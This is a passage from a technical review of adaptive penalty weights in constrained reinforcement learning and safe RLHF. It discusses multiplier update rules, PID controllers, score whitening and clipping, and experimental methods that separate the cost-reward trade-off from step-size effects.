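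Ji and colleagues don't state the value of the cap or compare runs with and without it. The paper's main text gives a capped update rule that adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ, while its appendix gives Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule with no cap. The two rules behave very differently when λ is large, so a reader can't tell which one the cap was stabilising.

One test compared fixed and adaptive values of λ, the weight on the safety penalty, from several starting values on Qwen2-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive weight, the final model won about 70 percent of comparisons with the original on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value. This is good evidence that adapting λ removes the difficult choice of a fixed value. The test didn't separate the possible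 causes of the gibberish, which include the wrong trade-off, large updates and too little restraint from the KL penalty.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models apply similar networks to robots. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one with an adaptive multiplier for each safety constraint. Costs counted events such as collisions and damage to fragile objects. They set the limit at 20 percent of the cost that an existing method, FLaRe, reached without a penalty. The table gives the success rate followed by the average cost per episode in simulated homes:

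| Task | Adaptive weights | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.865, 1.9 | 0.750, 4.8 | 0.822, 12.4 |
| Pick up an object | 0.928, 0.4 | 0.918, 7.5 | 0.912, 7.1 |
| Find and pick up | 0.637, 8.1 | 0.450, 18.2 | 0.605, 43.4 |

A more controlled test replaced SafeVLA's adaptive weights with fixed ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. The adaptive version succeeded more often than any fixed-weight version that met the same cost limit. As with language models, finding the right weight during training helped, although the test didn't control for the size of the updates.

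Some recent methods avoid a permanent weighted sum of reward and cost. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate which situations are safe, then maximises reward inside that region and trains recovery near its edge. Averaged over five benchmarks, its cost was 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 0.13 higher. It also replaced manual cost labels with scores from a vision-language model, so the new safety signal may account for part of the gain. For text, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* keeps the model's parameters frozen and makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, so there is no policy update whose size λ could affect.

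### Whitening and clipping the scores

RLHF programs often standardise the scores in each batch (reward whitening) or clip them to a fixed range. Dai and colleagues list neither among their settings. In the second and third rounds, they instead discouraged extreme scores by adding a small penalty on squared scores when training the reward and cost models. The ablations in Safe RLHF-V and SafeVLA cover factors such as the amount of preference data, the training scenes and the choice of λ, but not the treatment of scores. The effects of whitening and clipping on the trade-off therefore have to be derived algebraically.

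Whitening the combined reward and cost before subtracting the KL penalty changes the penalty's relative weight. If the program divides R − λC by its standard deviation σ_S and then subtracts β·KL, the effective KL coefficient in the original units is βσ_S. When reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, σ_S is √(1 + λ²), so a β of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.14 at λ = 1 and 0.91 at λ = 9. The increase is nearly the same as if the code divided R − λC, but not the KL penalty, by 1 + λ. Whitening after subtracting the KL penalty divides all three terms by the same number, which preserves their balance within the batch.

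Whitening the reward and cost separately avoids this dependence on λ, but the balance between the reward and the KL penalty can still drift. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation of the reward halves, a given difference in reward becomes twice as large after whitening, and the KL penalty counts half as much relative to it. The rule that updates λ must use the original cost scores, because zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Whitening subtracts the mean, so the average cost would always be zero, however harmful the answers.

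Clipping the combined score R − λC can remove the penalty for additional harm. If two answers both have a reward of 1 but have costs of 1 and 3, their combined scores are 0 and −2 at λ = 1, and −8 and −26 at λ = 9. Clipping to the range −5 to 5 leaves the first pair unchanged but raises both scores in the second pair to −5. The clipped scores then no longer favor the less harmful answer, although the designer raised λ to penalize harm more. Clipping R and C separately before applying λ keeps the difference, because both rewards and both costs are within the range.

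## What happens when the penalty weight keeps moving

An adaptive λ is part of a feedback loop. The policy's cost determines how λ changes, λ changes the direction and often the length of the next policy update, and that update changes the cost. Even if each update is sensible for the current λ, the cost can swing back and forth across the limit for much of a run.

### Why the basic update lags

The usual update for the penalty weight is λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)). While λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excess costs, J_C − d, so far. Control engineers call this integral control because the controller responds to the accumulated error instead of the current one.

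An integral controller eventually corrects a persistent error. The floor at zero can only raise λ, so the average excess cost over K rounds is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If η is 0.01 and λ goes from 0 to 7 in 1,000 rounds, the policy was on average no more than 0.7 over its limit. Chen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their method. But a bound on the average still allows a run to spend half its rounds 30 over the limit and half 30 under it.

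The weakness is that λ lags behind the cost. λ keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. It then stays too high while the cost keeps falling, and reaches its lowest point as the cost rises past the limit again. If the cost oscillates steadily, λ oscillates a quarter of a cycle behind it. Stooke and colleagues show this pattern in a run with Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

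Measuring the cost adds a further delay. In that setup, a 1,000-step episode spans about eight policy updates, so the cost of a finished episode partly reflects policies that training has already replaced.

### How the two learning rates shape the oscillation

A small model shows how the policy's step size enters the loop. Let e be the excess cost, c the length of the cost gradient, h the curvature of the objective and λ* the multiplier that holds the cost at the limit. With one parameter and plain gradient steps, each round changes e and λ by roughly

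Δe = −αh·e − αc²(λ − λ*)

Δλ = η·e

These are the equations of a weight on a spring with friction. Stooke and colleagues derive the version for many parameters, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, and there too the curvature supplies the friction. The product αη determines how fast the system moves, and the ratio α/η determines whether it oscillates. The damping ratio is

ζ = (h/2c) · √(α/η)

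and there is no oscillation once ζ reaches 1. Suppose α is 0.01, c and h are both 1, and the policy starts exactly at its limit with λ = 0 when the right value is 1:

| η | Damping ratio ζ | Highest excess cost | λ overshoots by | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 0.74 | 0% | no cycle |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 16% | 726 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 44% | 324 |
| 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 67% | 158 |

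A faster multiplier makes the swings in cost smaller and shorter, but the swings in λ larger. Changing the policy's learning rate works the other way. With η at 0.01, raising α to 0.04 gives the same damping and the same highest cost as the first row, but four times as fast. Anything that alters the effective step size, such as a different optimiser or a new normalisation, therefore also retunes the multiplier, even if η stays the same. The model leaves out noise and delays, which usually make oscillation worse.

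### What the convergence proofs require

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that the two updates converge if their learning rates, α_k for the policy and η_k for the multiplier in round k, satisfy three conditions:

- Σα_k = Ση_k = ∞
- Σ(α_k² + η_k²) < ∞
- η_k/α_k → 0

The first condition keeps the rates from shrinking so fast that learning stops early, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for noise to average out. The third is the two-timescale condition, which makes the multiplier change ever more slowly relative to the policy. For example, a policy rate of α_k = k^(−0.6) and a multiplier rate of η_k = 1/k satisfy all three, and after 1,000 rounds the multiplier's rate is about 6 percent of the policy's. The policy that the updates reach also meets the cost limit, provided that every local minimum of the expected cost meets it.

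*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) describes a standard nested-loop procedure in which the policy converges before each change to the penalty weight λ. The two updates can instead run in parallel if λ moves slowly enough, because the policy then nearly adapts to the current λ before λ changes much. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) still relies on this ordering, updating the policy fastest, a learned safety certificate more slowly, and the penalty weight slowest.

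In the spring model, the third condition makes ζ grow without bound, so the oscillation disappears. But cost peaks higher, as in the table's first row. Stooke and colleagues object that a slow multiplier may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

The condition applies to the policy's effective step size. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ shrinks that step under plain gradient ascent, but Tessler and colleagues cap λ, which limits the shrinkage, so the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's still goes to zero. Most programs keep both learning rates constant, which breaks the second and third conditions anyway. The actual ratio then matters, and at λ = 9 the division makes it ten times larger than the ratio of the two learning rates.

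Chen and colleagues do not shrink the multiplier's learning rate over time. Their bound on the multiplier's error has three terms: one that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, one that grows with the multiplier's learning rate, and one that averages how far each policy falls short of the best policy for its λ. The policy's step size affects the bound through the third term.

Tessler and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25 percent on average motor torque. On HalfCheetah, a fixed weight of 0.1 reduced torque to 14 percent but also reduced the reward to slightly below zero. With the adaptive multiplier λ, torque ended at 27 percent, a little over the limit, and the reward was 1,547. Their critic learns the reward minus the weighted cost, r − λc, as a single signal, so its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate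 critics for reward and cost to avoid this extra lag.

### How dividing by 1 + λ changes the loop

Near the solution, dividing the policy gradient by 1 + λ reduces the damping ratio ζ by a factor of √(1 + λ). If ζ is 1 without the division at λ = 9, the division lowers it to 0.32, and λ overshoots by about 35 percent. The division prevents long policy steps, but it can therefore also cause oscillation. Adam cancels much of the division's effect while λ changes slowly, but lags after a sudden change.

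The division also affects how quickly a large multiplier loses its influence. The cost's share of the weight is u = λ/(1 + λ), and its response to a small change in λ is

du/dλ = 1/(1 + λ)²

The weight on cost, u = λ/(1 + λ), changes with λ at a rate of 1/(1 + λ)². This rate is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 9, so the same small change in λ has 25 times less effect at the higher value. Suppose λ has reached 19, the policy's cost has dropped to 15 against a limit of 25, and η is 0.01, so that λ falls by 0.1 per round. The first 100 rounds bring λ down to 9 but u only from 0.95 to 0.90, so the policy update still puts at least 90 percent of its weight on cost even though the policy is already safe. The next 80 rounds bring u to 0.5, and the last 10 bring it to zero.

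Without the division, the update would turn back towards the reward just as slowly, but with the reward gradient at full length.

Those 100 extra rounds are another reason to cap λ, as Safe RLHF-V does. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the plain update with an upper and a lower bound on λ. It combines the advantages as A_R − λA_C, with no division, so the upper bound also limits how much λ can enlarge the gradient.

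Safe RLHF updates λ with a logarithmic rule that speeds up as λ grows. Each point of excess cost moves u = λ/(1 + λ) by roughly u² times the learning rate. The u² factor is 0.81 at λ = 9, so a large penalty weight can fall quickly, but only 0.008 at λ = 0.1, so a small one takes a long time to grow.

### PID control, step by step

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. In each round the program:

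1. computes the excess cost, Δ = J_C − d
2. computes the rise in cost since the last measurement, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)
3. updates the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. sets λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

The three constants K are called gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the basic update remains, and K_I plays the part of η. Take a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = K_D = 0.1, a previous cost of 35 and a running total of 100:

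| Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.20 |
| 55 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.50 |
| 45 | 1.70 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.70 |
| 30 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 1.70 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.55 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

The integral term peaks when the cost is nearly back at the limit. The full λ peaks when the cost does and is almost zero by the last round, although the running total has barely fallen.

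The proportional term adds friction. In the spring model, the damping ratio becomes

ζ = (h + c²K_P)/(2c) · √(α/η)

so with α and η both at 0.01, a K_P of 1 doubles ζ from 0.5 to 1 and stops the oscillation. This friction still depends on α, so a change that shortens the policy's steps weakens it. The derivative term makes λ respond to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues ignore falls in cost there so that the term never slows an improvement, and they warn that derivative control can be unstable. The integral term has to stay, because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the limit, where λ usually has to be positive.

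Both new terms react directly to noise in the cost estimate. In the experiments, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term over roughly 20 rounds and measured the rise in cost over 15, both of which bring back some of the delay.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested PPO with different gains on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. In DoggoGoal2, where the robot walks to a series of goals under a cost limit of 50, integral control alone produced large, slow swings in cost at low K_I. As K_I rose, the swings became smaller and faster, as in the spring model, and then disappeared, but high values of K_I reduced the return. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for any K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high up to a K_I of about 0.1.

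In all four tasks, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

The DoggoButton1 results suggest why a fast multiplier lowers reward. With K_I at 0.1 and no proportional term, the cost responded quickly, but u kept jumping between near 0 and near 1. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, u was fairly steady, which let the policy learn from its reward in every round. Jumping between 0 and 1 gives the reward the same average weight as a steady 0.5, so part of the lost reward probably comes from updates that undo each other.

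Step size may also matter. With two gradients of length 1 at the angle of the running example, the divided gradient has length 1 at either extreme of u and 0.45 in the middle. Under plain gradient ascent, a policy whose u swings between the extremes would therefore take steps more than twice as long as one whose u stays at 0.5. Stooke and colleagues did not report how far each update moved the policy, so their experiments can't separate the effect of a steadier direction from that of shorter steps.

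Another test raised the cost limit in PointGoal1 from 10 to 35 partway through training. With a derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

### Later controllers

PI control, which leaves out the derivative term, has also worked outside reinforcement learning. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) tests it on an image classifier that could use at most 30 percent of the channels in each layer. The basic update left the layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit. PI control left them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above it, and raised test accuracy from 84.1 to 86.2 percent.

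They also explain why momentum, which helps when training ordinary networks, is a bad choice for λ. Momentum is equivalent to PI control with a negative proportional gain, which removes damping from the loop. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, the equivalent gains are K_I = 0.1 and K_P = −0.9. They deliberately did not change the network's own optimiser, so their results don't cover its step size.

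Sohrabi and colleagues also tested an older remedy for slow release, which resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. It avoided the overshoot, but some layers finished as much as 1.2 points over the limit. In reinforcement learning, one lucky batch of episodes could trigger the reset. A sudden drop in λ can also leave Adam's steps too short for thousands of updates if the program doesn't divide by 1 + λ.

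*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the running total of violations with a weighted average, so old violations fade. This shortens the release but loses the integral term's main benefit. At the limit, the average excess is zero and λ would be too, so the policy has to stay over the limit to keep λ positive. If K_P and K_I add up to 0.1, holding λ at 2 takes a constant excess of 20. The printed algorithm differs from the formula in the text and never lets the average fall, which would avoid this problem but also prevent the release. Unusually, the policy update has its own KL limit, and multiplying the whole weighted objective by a constant doesn't change that limit. The paper doesn't test how much the KL limit contributes to the method's low number of violations.

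Several recent methods get a proportional term from the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. *SPPID* (2026) describes the PID rule for reinforcement learning as heuristic, but cites a proof that PI control is equivalent to the basic updates on this augmented objective. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the augmented Lagrangian to stabilise a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

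*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the stored multiplier from the weight that training applies. The applied weight is max(0, stored value + ρ·excess), and the stored value moves only part of the way towards it each round. With a stored value of 2, ρ = 0.3 and a cost 10 under the limit, the applied weight drops to zero at once, while the stored value falls gradually, so it absorbs less noise. The tests covered allocation and ranking problems, not reinforcement learning, and the update doesn't rescale the gradient when the weight changes.

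Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control, which estimates everything that moves the cost apart from λ and tries to cancel it. The final formula amounts to a PID controller with linked gains and a moving target. The target starts at the policy's initial cost and descends smoothly to the limit, so λ doesn't build up as much early in training. (The printed model of the loop has λ pushing the cost up, but the final formula is the right one for a λ that pushes it down.) The table shows how much of training the policy spent over its limit in two robot tasks, averaged over five runs:

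| Rule for λ | PPO, CarPush | PPO, RacecarGoal | TRPO, CarPush | TRPO, RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 68% | 81% | 55% | 64% |
| PID | 62% | 72% | 45% | 49% |
| Disturbance rejection | 42% | 47% | 29% | 34% |

The TRPO results come closest to separating the timing of λ from its effect on step size, because λ has little control over the length of a TRPO step. The new controller still reduced violations by 47 percent in both tasks with TRPO, compared with 38 and 42 percent with PPO, so better timing seems to help apart from any effect on step size. The evidence is limited, because results varied widely between runs and the comparison was not designed to test this. The controller also needs tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of training over the limit from 20 to 70 percent.

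Of these methods, only Chen and colleagues' deliberately adjusts the policy's learning rate as λ changes. They tested constant and adaptive learning rates with the same PID gains, so the comparison separates the effect of the learning-rate rule from that of the multiplier's controller. But they recorded only the learning rate, not how far the policy moved. In the spring model, lowering α when λ is large reduces the damping, so their rule may work partly because the PID controller's proportional term restores some of it.

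## Separating the trade-off from the step size in experiments

If an experiment trains policies at several values of the penalty weight λ, with the same learning rate and number of training steps, λ changes both what the policy learns and how fast it learns. A run with a heavy penalty may end with low safety cost and low reward because the policy is cautious, or because it hasn't learned the task yet.

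Caution and undertraining are especially hard to tell apart when breaking the limit takes skill. If a simulated robot is rewarded for running and penalized for exceeding a speed limit, a robot that can barely walk will never exceed the limit. The best learning rate may also differ between weights, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test at λ = 1 and λ = 5, so a comparison at a single rate can favour one weight by chance.

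### A sweep over 25 penalty weights

Spoor and colleagues trained ten policies per task at each fixed weight in their sweep. The Point robot navigates in four of the eight tasks, and a simulated robot runs under a speed limit in the other four. For each task, they plotted average return against average cost to get an empirical frontier, a curve showing the return the policies earned at each level of cost.

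The curves had different shapes. On PointCircle1, return rose steeply until the cost reached about 20 and only slightly after that. On PointButton1, return rose at a roughly constant rate with cost. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and steep again after that. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the slope of the curve, rather than the limit's numerical value, determines how restrictive a limit is. They recommend testing every method at several limits.

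They also compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: a fixed weight read off the sweep, the basic adaptive update and a PID controller. The table gives average returns in the speed-limit tasks, with costs in brackets and the two adaptive rules combined into a range:

| Task | Fixed, limit 25 | Adaptive, limit 25 | Fixed, limit 400 | Adaptive, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 (6) | 1,444 to 1,683 (25 to 27) | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 to 1,713 (347 to 358) |
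| Walker2d | 2,669 (3) | 3,128 to 3,132 (23 to 30) | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 to 4,089 (382 to 418) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 (5) | 2,746 to 2,965 (17 to 22) | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 to 3,366 (315 to 387) |
| Ant | −2,602 (1) | 3,332 to 3,387 (19 to 28) | 4,023 (506) | 2,204 to 2,727 (323 to 377) |

No method was best throughout. On Ant, the fixed weight for a limit of 25 produced almost no cost, which would make it the safest in the table if judged by cost alone, but its average return was negative. The standard deviation of the return was 6,697, so some runs must have gone badly wrong.

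The Ant results also show that some adaptive runs ended far from the best policy. Both adaptive rules produced lower returns at a limit of 400 than at 25, but the best possible return can't be lower at 400, because any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400.

An earlier version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* covered only the navigation tasks, at a limit of 25. There the basic adaptive update matched the best fixed λ on two tasks and beat it on PointButton1 and PointPush1. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to a very different course of learning. One difference could be the reward's weight early in training. In the revised version, the adaptive λ starts at 1, which gives the reward half the weight, while the fixed λ of 4.33 on PointButton1 gives it 19 percent throughout. PointPush1 doesn't fit this explanation, because its fixed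 λ of 0.73 gives the reward 58 percent, more than the adaptive update does at the start.

The comparison provides little evidence about PID control in general, because the controller was tested with only one setting and had no derivative term. According to the printed formulas, its running total also changed λ 350 times more slowly than the basic update.

### What the sweep held constant

Every run in the sweep divided the gradient by 1 + λ and used the balancing factor β, which isn't in OmniSafe's standard PPO-Lagrangian code. Because of the division, the reward's share of the weight is ten times as large at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 10. Under plain gradient ascent, the run at λ = 10 would need 350 million steps instead of 35 million to give the reward gradient the same total weight as in the run at λ = 0.1.

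The set-up also had features that even out the step size. Adam, if the runs used it, cancels most of a constant scale factor. The program also had a KL target of 0.02 per batch, with up to 20 passes over the data. If early stopping took effect at every λ, all the runs moved their policies about equally far per batch, but Spoor and colleagues don't report how often it took effect. Either way, early stopping doesn't give the reward a larger share of each step.

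The effect on the frontiers can only be inferred. If the runs with heavy penalties were undertrained, their return is too low for their cost, and the low-cost end of each curve is steeper than the true trade-off. A cost limit in that region would then look more restrictive than it is. Slow reward learning probably doesn't explain the second steep stretch on Hopper, because those high-cost runs had small penalty weights.

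The factor β could also exaggerate how sensitive the results are to λ. With exact gradients, a balanced update can settle on the frontier only at λ = 1, so weights just below and just above 1 would produce very different policies. Six of the eight weights that Spoor and colleagues chose for a limit of 25 were between 0.73 and 1.7.

### A check on finished runs

For fixed weights, a little algebra can reveal undertraining without any new runs. Let R₁ and C₁ be the reward and cost of the best policy at λ₁, and R₂ and C₂ those of the best policy at a larger weight, λ₂. Each policy must score at least as well as the other at its own weight:

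R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

If C₁ is greater than C₂, rearranging gives

λ₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂)/(C₁ − C₂) ≤ λ₂

If each run has found the best policy for its own weight, the reward given up per unit of cost saved must lie between the two weights. Suppose a run at λ = 1 ends with a reward of 20 and a cost of 10, and a run at λ = 5 ends with a reward of 2 and a cost of 8. The second run gives up 9 units of reward per unit of cost saved, which is above the upper limit of 5. With λ = 5, the first policy scores −30 and the second scores −38, so the policy trained at λ = 1 does better even on the second run's objective. The run at λ = 5 was therefore either undertrained or stuck.

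In the four speed-limit tasks, the ratios between Spoor and colleagues' two fixed-weight results are 1.6 on Hopper, 4.1 on Walker2d, 4.4 on HalfCheetah and 13.1 on Ant. The larger weight was never above 1.7, so all four ratios would break the rule if λ applied to raw rewards and costs. But β changes the weight in raw units to βλ. For the ratios to satisfy the rule, β would have to be at least 1.5 on Hopper, 3.4 on Walker2d, 2.6 on HalfCheetah and 10 on Ant, which is possible. Publishing β with the results would help show whether they break the rule.

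### Fixed weights in multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network on several tasks face a similar problem. The simplest approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, but many papers propose methods that adapt the weights or the gradients during training. In 2022, two studies compared these methods with well-tuned weighted sums.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added the task losses together, each with a weight of 1, and compared this plain sum with five kinds of specialised method. They used three image datasets and Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks for reinforcement learning. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the tasks' gradients, beat it on Meta-World. PCGrad no longer did so after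 Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience, regularised the policy and normalised the rewards differently. Training on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights and the learning rate together. For translation from English into two languages, they trained a model at every combination of nine weightings and six learning rates, or 54 models for each frontier. They set the weights through each language's share of the training batch, so the weights added up to one. With French and Chinese, the adaptive methods only reached points on the frontier that fixed weights had already reached.

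Models trained at poor learning rates formed their own trade-off curves, which were worse than the best frontier. A sweep at a single learning rate could produce one of these curves, and a researcher could not tell from the curve alone that a better one existed.

Running more random seeds doesn't solve this problem. Xin and colleagues simulated searches that tried only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large when they shifted this coarse grid as when they changed the seed. Spoor and colleagues' sweep, which used ten seeds at one learning rate, may therefore have measured the smaller source of error. However, Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning as an open question.

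The two studies reached different conclusions about how much the weights matter. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, one task's loss is about ten times as large as the other's. Kurin and colleagues found that the plain sum of the losses still did as well as the specialised methods. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs came from giving the task with the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

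Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, added the choice of optimiser to the list of confounders. They returned to a small test problem that had been used to show the advantage of CAGrad, another specialised method, when it was introduced. With Adam and the original learning rate of 0.001, CAGrad reached the optimum from every starting point within 57,700 steps, while the plain sum failed to do so in 100,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, the plain sum needed 9,015 steps and CAGrad 11,239, so the original comparison had used a learning rate that favoured CAGrad.

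The optimiser also changed how methods ranked on real data. For one network on Cityscapes, uncertainty weighting performed best with Adam, but CAGrad performed best with stochastic gradient descent, even though Elich and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each combination. They also found that differences in gradient length distinguish multi-task from single-task training more than differences in direction do.

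Later work has looked for better ways to choose fixed weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) proposes population-based training, which adjusts the weights across many parallel runs. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports that well-performing weights tend to give the tasks gradients of similar length. Balanced gradients are therefore a sensible default when all tasks matter. In safe reinforcement learning, though, λ has to bring the cost down to its limit, and the value that does so may not be the easiest to train with.

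### A KL budget for each objective

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, replace weights with KL budgets. Each objective k has a budget ε_k, which limits how far that objective can pull the policy from its current behaviour. For each objective separately, the program computes an improved action distribution:

q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( Q_k(s,a)/η_k )

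Q_k is the expected total of objective k after the agent takes action a. The program chooses the temperature η_k so that the average KL divergence between q_k and the old policy equals the budget. It then fits one new policy to all the q_k distributions, with a separate limit on the policy's total change.

Suppose a policy chooses between a risky and a safe action with equal probability. The risky action has the higher reward, and the safe action has the lower cost. With a budget of 0.01, the reward's distribution is 57:43 (risky to safe). With a budget of 0.002, the cost's distribution is 47:53. The best fit to both is their average, about 52:48. Multiplying all rewards by twenty also multiplies the reward's η_k by twenty, so the result stays the same. The trade-off depends mainly on the ratio of the budgets, while the separate limit caps the step size.

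Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared budgets with a weighted sum that had its own KL limit, so larger rewards couldn't lengthen the steps in either method. In a test with three actions, they multiplied one objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum policy switched to the action that was best for that objective, even though its weight was 0.1 and the other objective's was 0.9. The policy trained with budgets didn't change.

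In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run while using little energy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues measured each frontier by the area it covered beyond a poor reference policy. Budgets produced an area 18 percent larger than weights did. When the energy penalty was multiplied by ten, the area with budgets was 2.7 times the area with weights. This larger gap is better evidence that budgets are convenient than that weighted sums have a basic limit, because dividing the energy weight by ten would have restored the original objective. On a task that involved imitating human movement, the weighted sum covered the larger volume.

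Another drawback of KL budgets is that they don't correspond to a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost, or ensure that the policy meets a given cost limit. When the differences in expected cost become small, η_k shrinks with them, so cost still uses its full budget. Standardising costs before weighting them, as in Constrained GRPO, has a similar effect on small differences. To stop the policy from giving up reward for unnecessary safety, a designer would have to lower the cost budget once the policy was within its cost limit.

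### Measurements to record

A researcher who wants to know whether λ changes the trade-off, the step size or both can start by recording four things during training:

- the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update
- the clip fraction, meaning the share of recorded actions whose gradient PPO's clipping has removed
- the lengths of the reward gradient and the cost gradient
- the cosine of the angle between them

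The clip fraction can't replace the KL divergence. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a bounded probability ratio doesn't necessarily bound the KL divergence. PPO checks the ratio only for actions in the batch. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the first action's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence is 1.2. The program should therefore compute the divergence from the full action distributions.

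The formula for ‖g_R − λg_C‖² predicts the length of the weighted gradient at each λ from the lengths of g_R and g_C and the cosine between them. If that length grows tenfold across a sweep and the KL divergence grows about a hundredfold, almost all of the change in scale is reaching the policy. If the KL divergence stays flat, something such as Adam or early stopping is offsetting the change.

Sampling noise makes measured gradients too long and usually pulls the cosine between them towards zero. Splitting the batch into two independent halves and taking the dot product of the two estimates of g_R gives an unbiased estimate of its squared length. The same works for g_C. Computing the gradients separately at every step also slows training, from about 12 steps per second to 5 in Xin and colleagues' translation runs. Kurin and colleagues measured the gradient's length only once every 100 updates,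 which is enough to show a trend.

### Reruns that separate the causes

The next step is to repeat the comparison at matched KL divergence. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the step, the learning rate for the next attempt should be

α_new = α · √(target KL / measured KL)

If a run at λ = 9 averages 0.04 per update and the target is 0.01, the learning rate should be halved. Multiplying the loss by a constant is not a substitute with Adam, which largely cancels the constant. For the same reason, *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns against scaling each task's gradient when each task has its own Adam optimiser. If a program used separate Adam optimisers for reward and cost, multiplying the cost gradient by a constant λ would have almost no effect.

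Alternatively, an experiment can try several learning rates at each λ. The best run for each λ is the one with the highest J_R − λJ_C, the objective it was trained to maximise. Choosing by reward alone would favour policies that have not yet learned to respond to the penalty, and choosing by cost alone would favour robots that do nothing. With five values of λ, four learning rates and five seeds, this takes 100 runs.

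Matching the KL divergence doesn't increase the reward's share of the update, so the runs with the heaviest penalties should also continue for several times as long. Measuring the final gradient, as Kurin and colleagues did, is a first check that takes less compute. They found that two specialised methods ended with a large gradient on the plain sum, so those methods had not finished optimising it. Similarly, if g_R − λg_C is still large at the end of a fixed-weight run, after allowing for noise, the policy hasn't converged.

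The last reruns change the units. Multiplying the combined advantage by ten doesn't change the trade-off, so any lasting difference in the results comes from scale. Multiplying both the rewards and λ by ten also preserves the trade-off, but it shows the effect of dividing by 1 + λ. If λ was originally 1, the gradient after division keeps its direction but becomes 1.8 times as long. A third version multiplies only the rewards, to test whether λ applies to raw or normalised signals. Larger rewards also change the critic's errors, so the critic needs its own normalisation in these tests.

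| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| KL per update rises with λ, and the runs become alike at matched KL | λ acted mainly through the step size |
| KL is similar at every λ, but longer training raises reward at high λ without raising cost | The heavy-penalty runs were undertrained |
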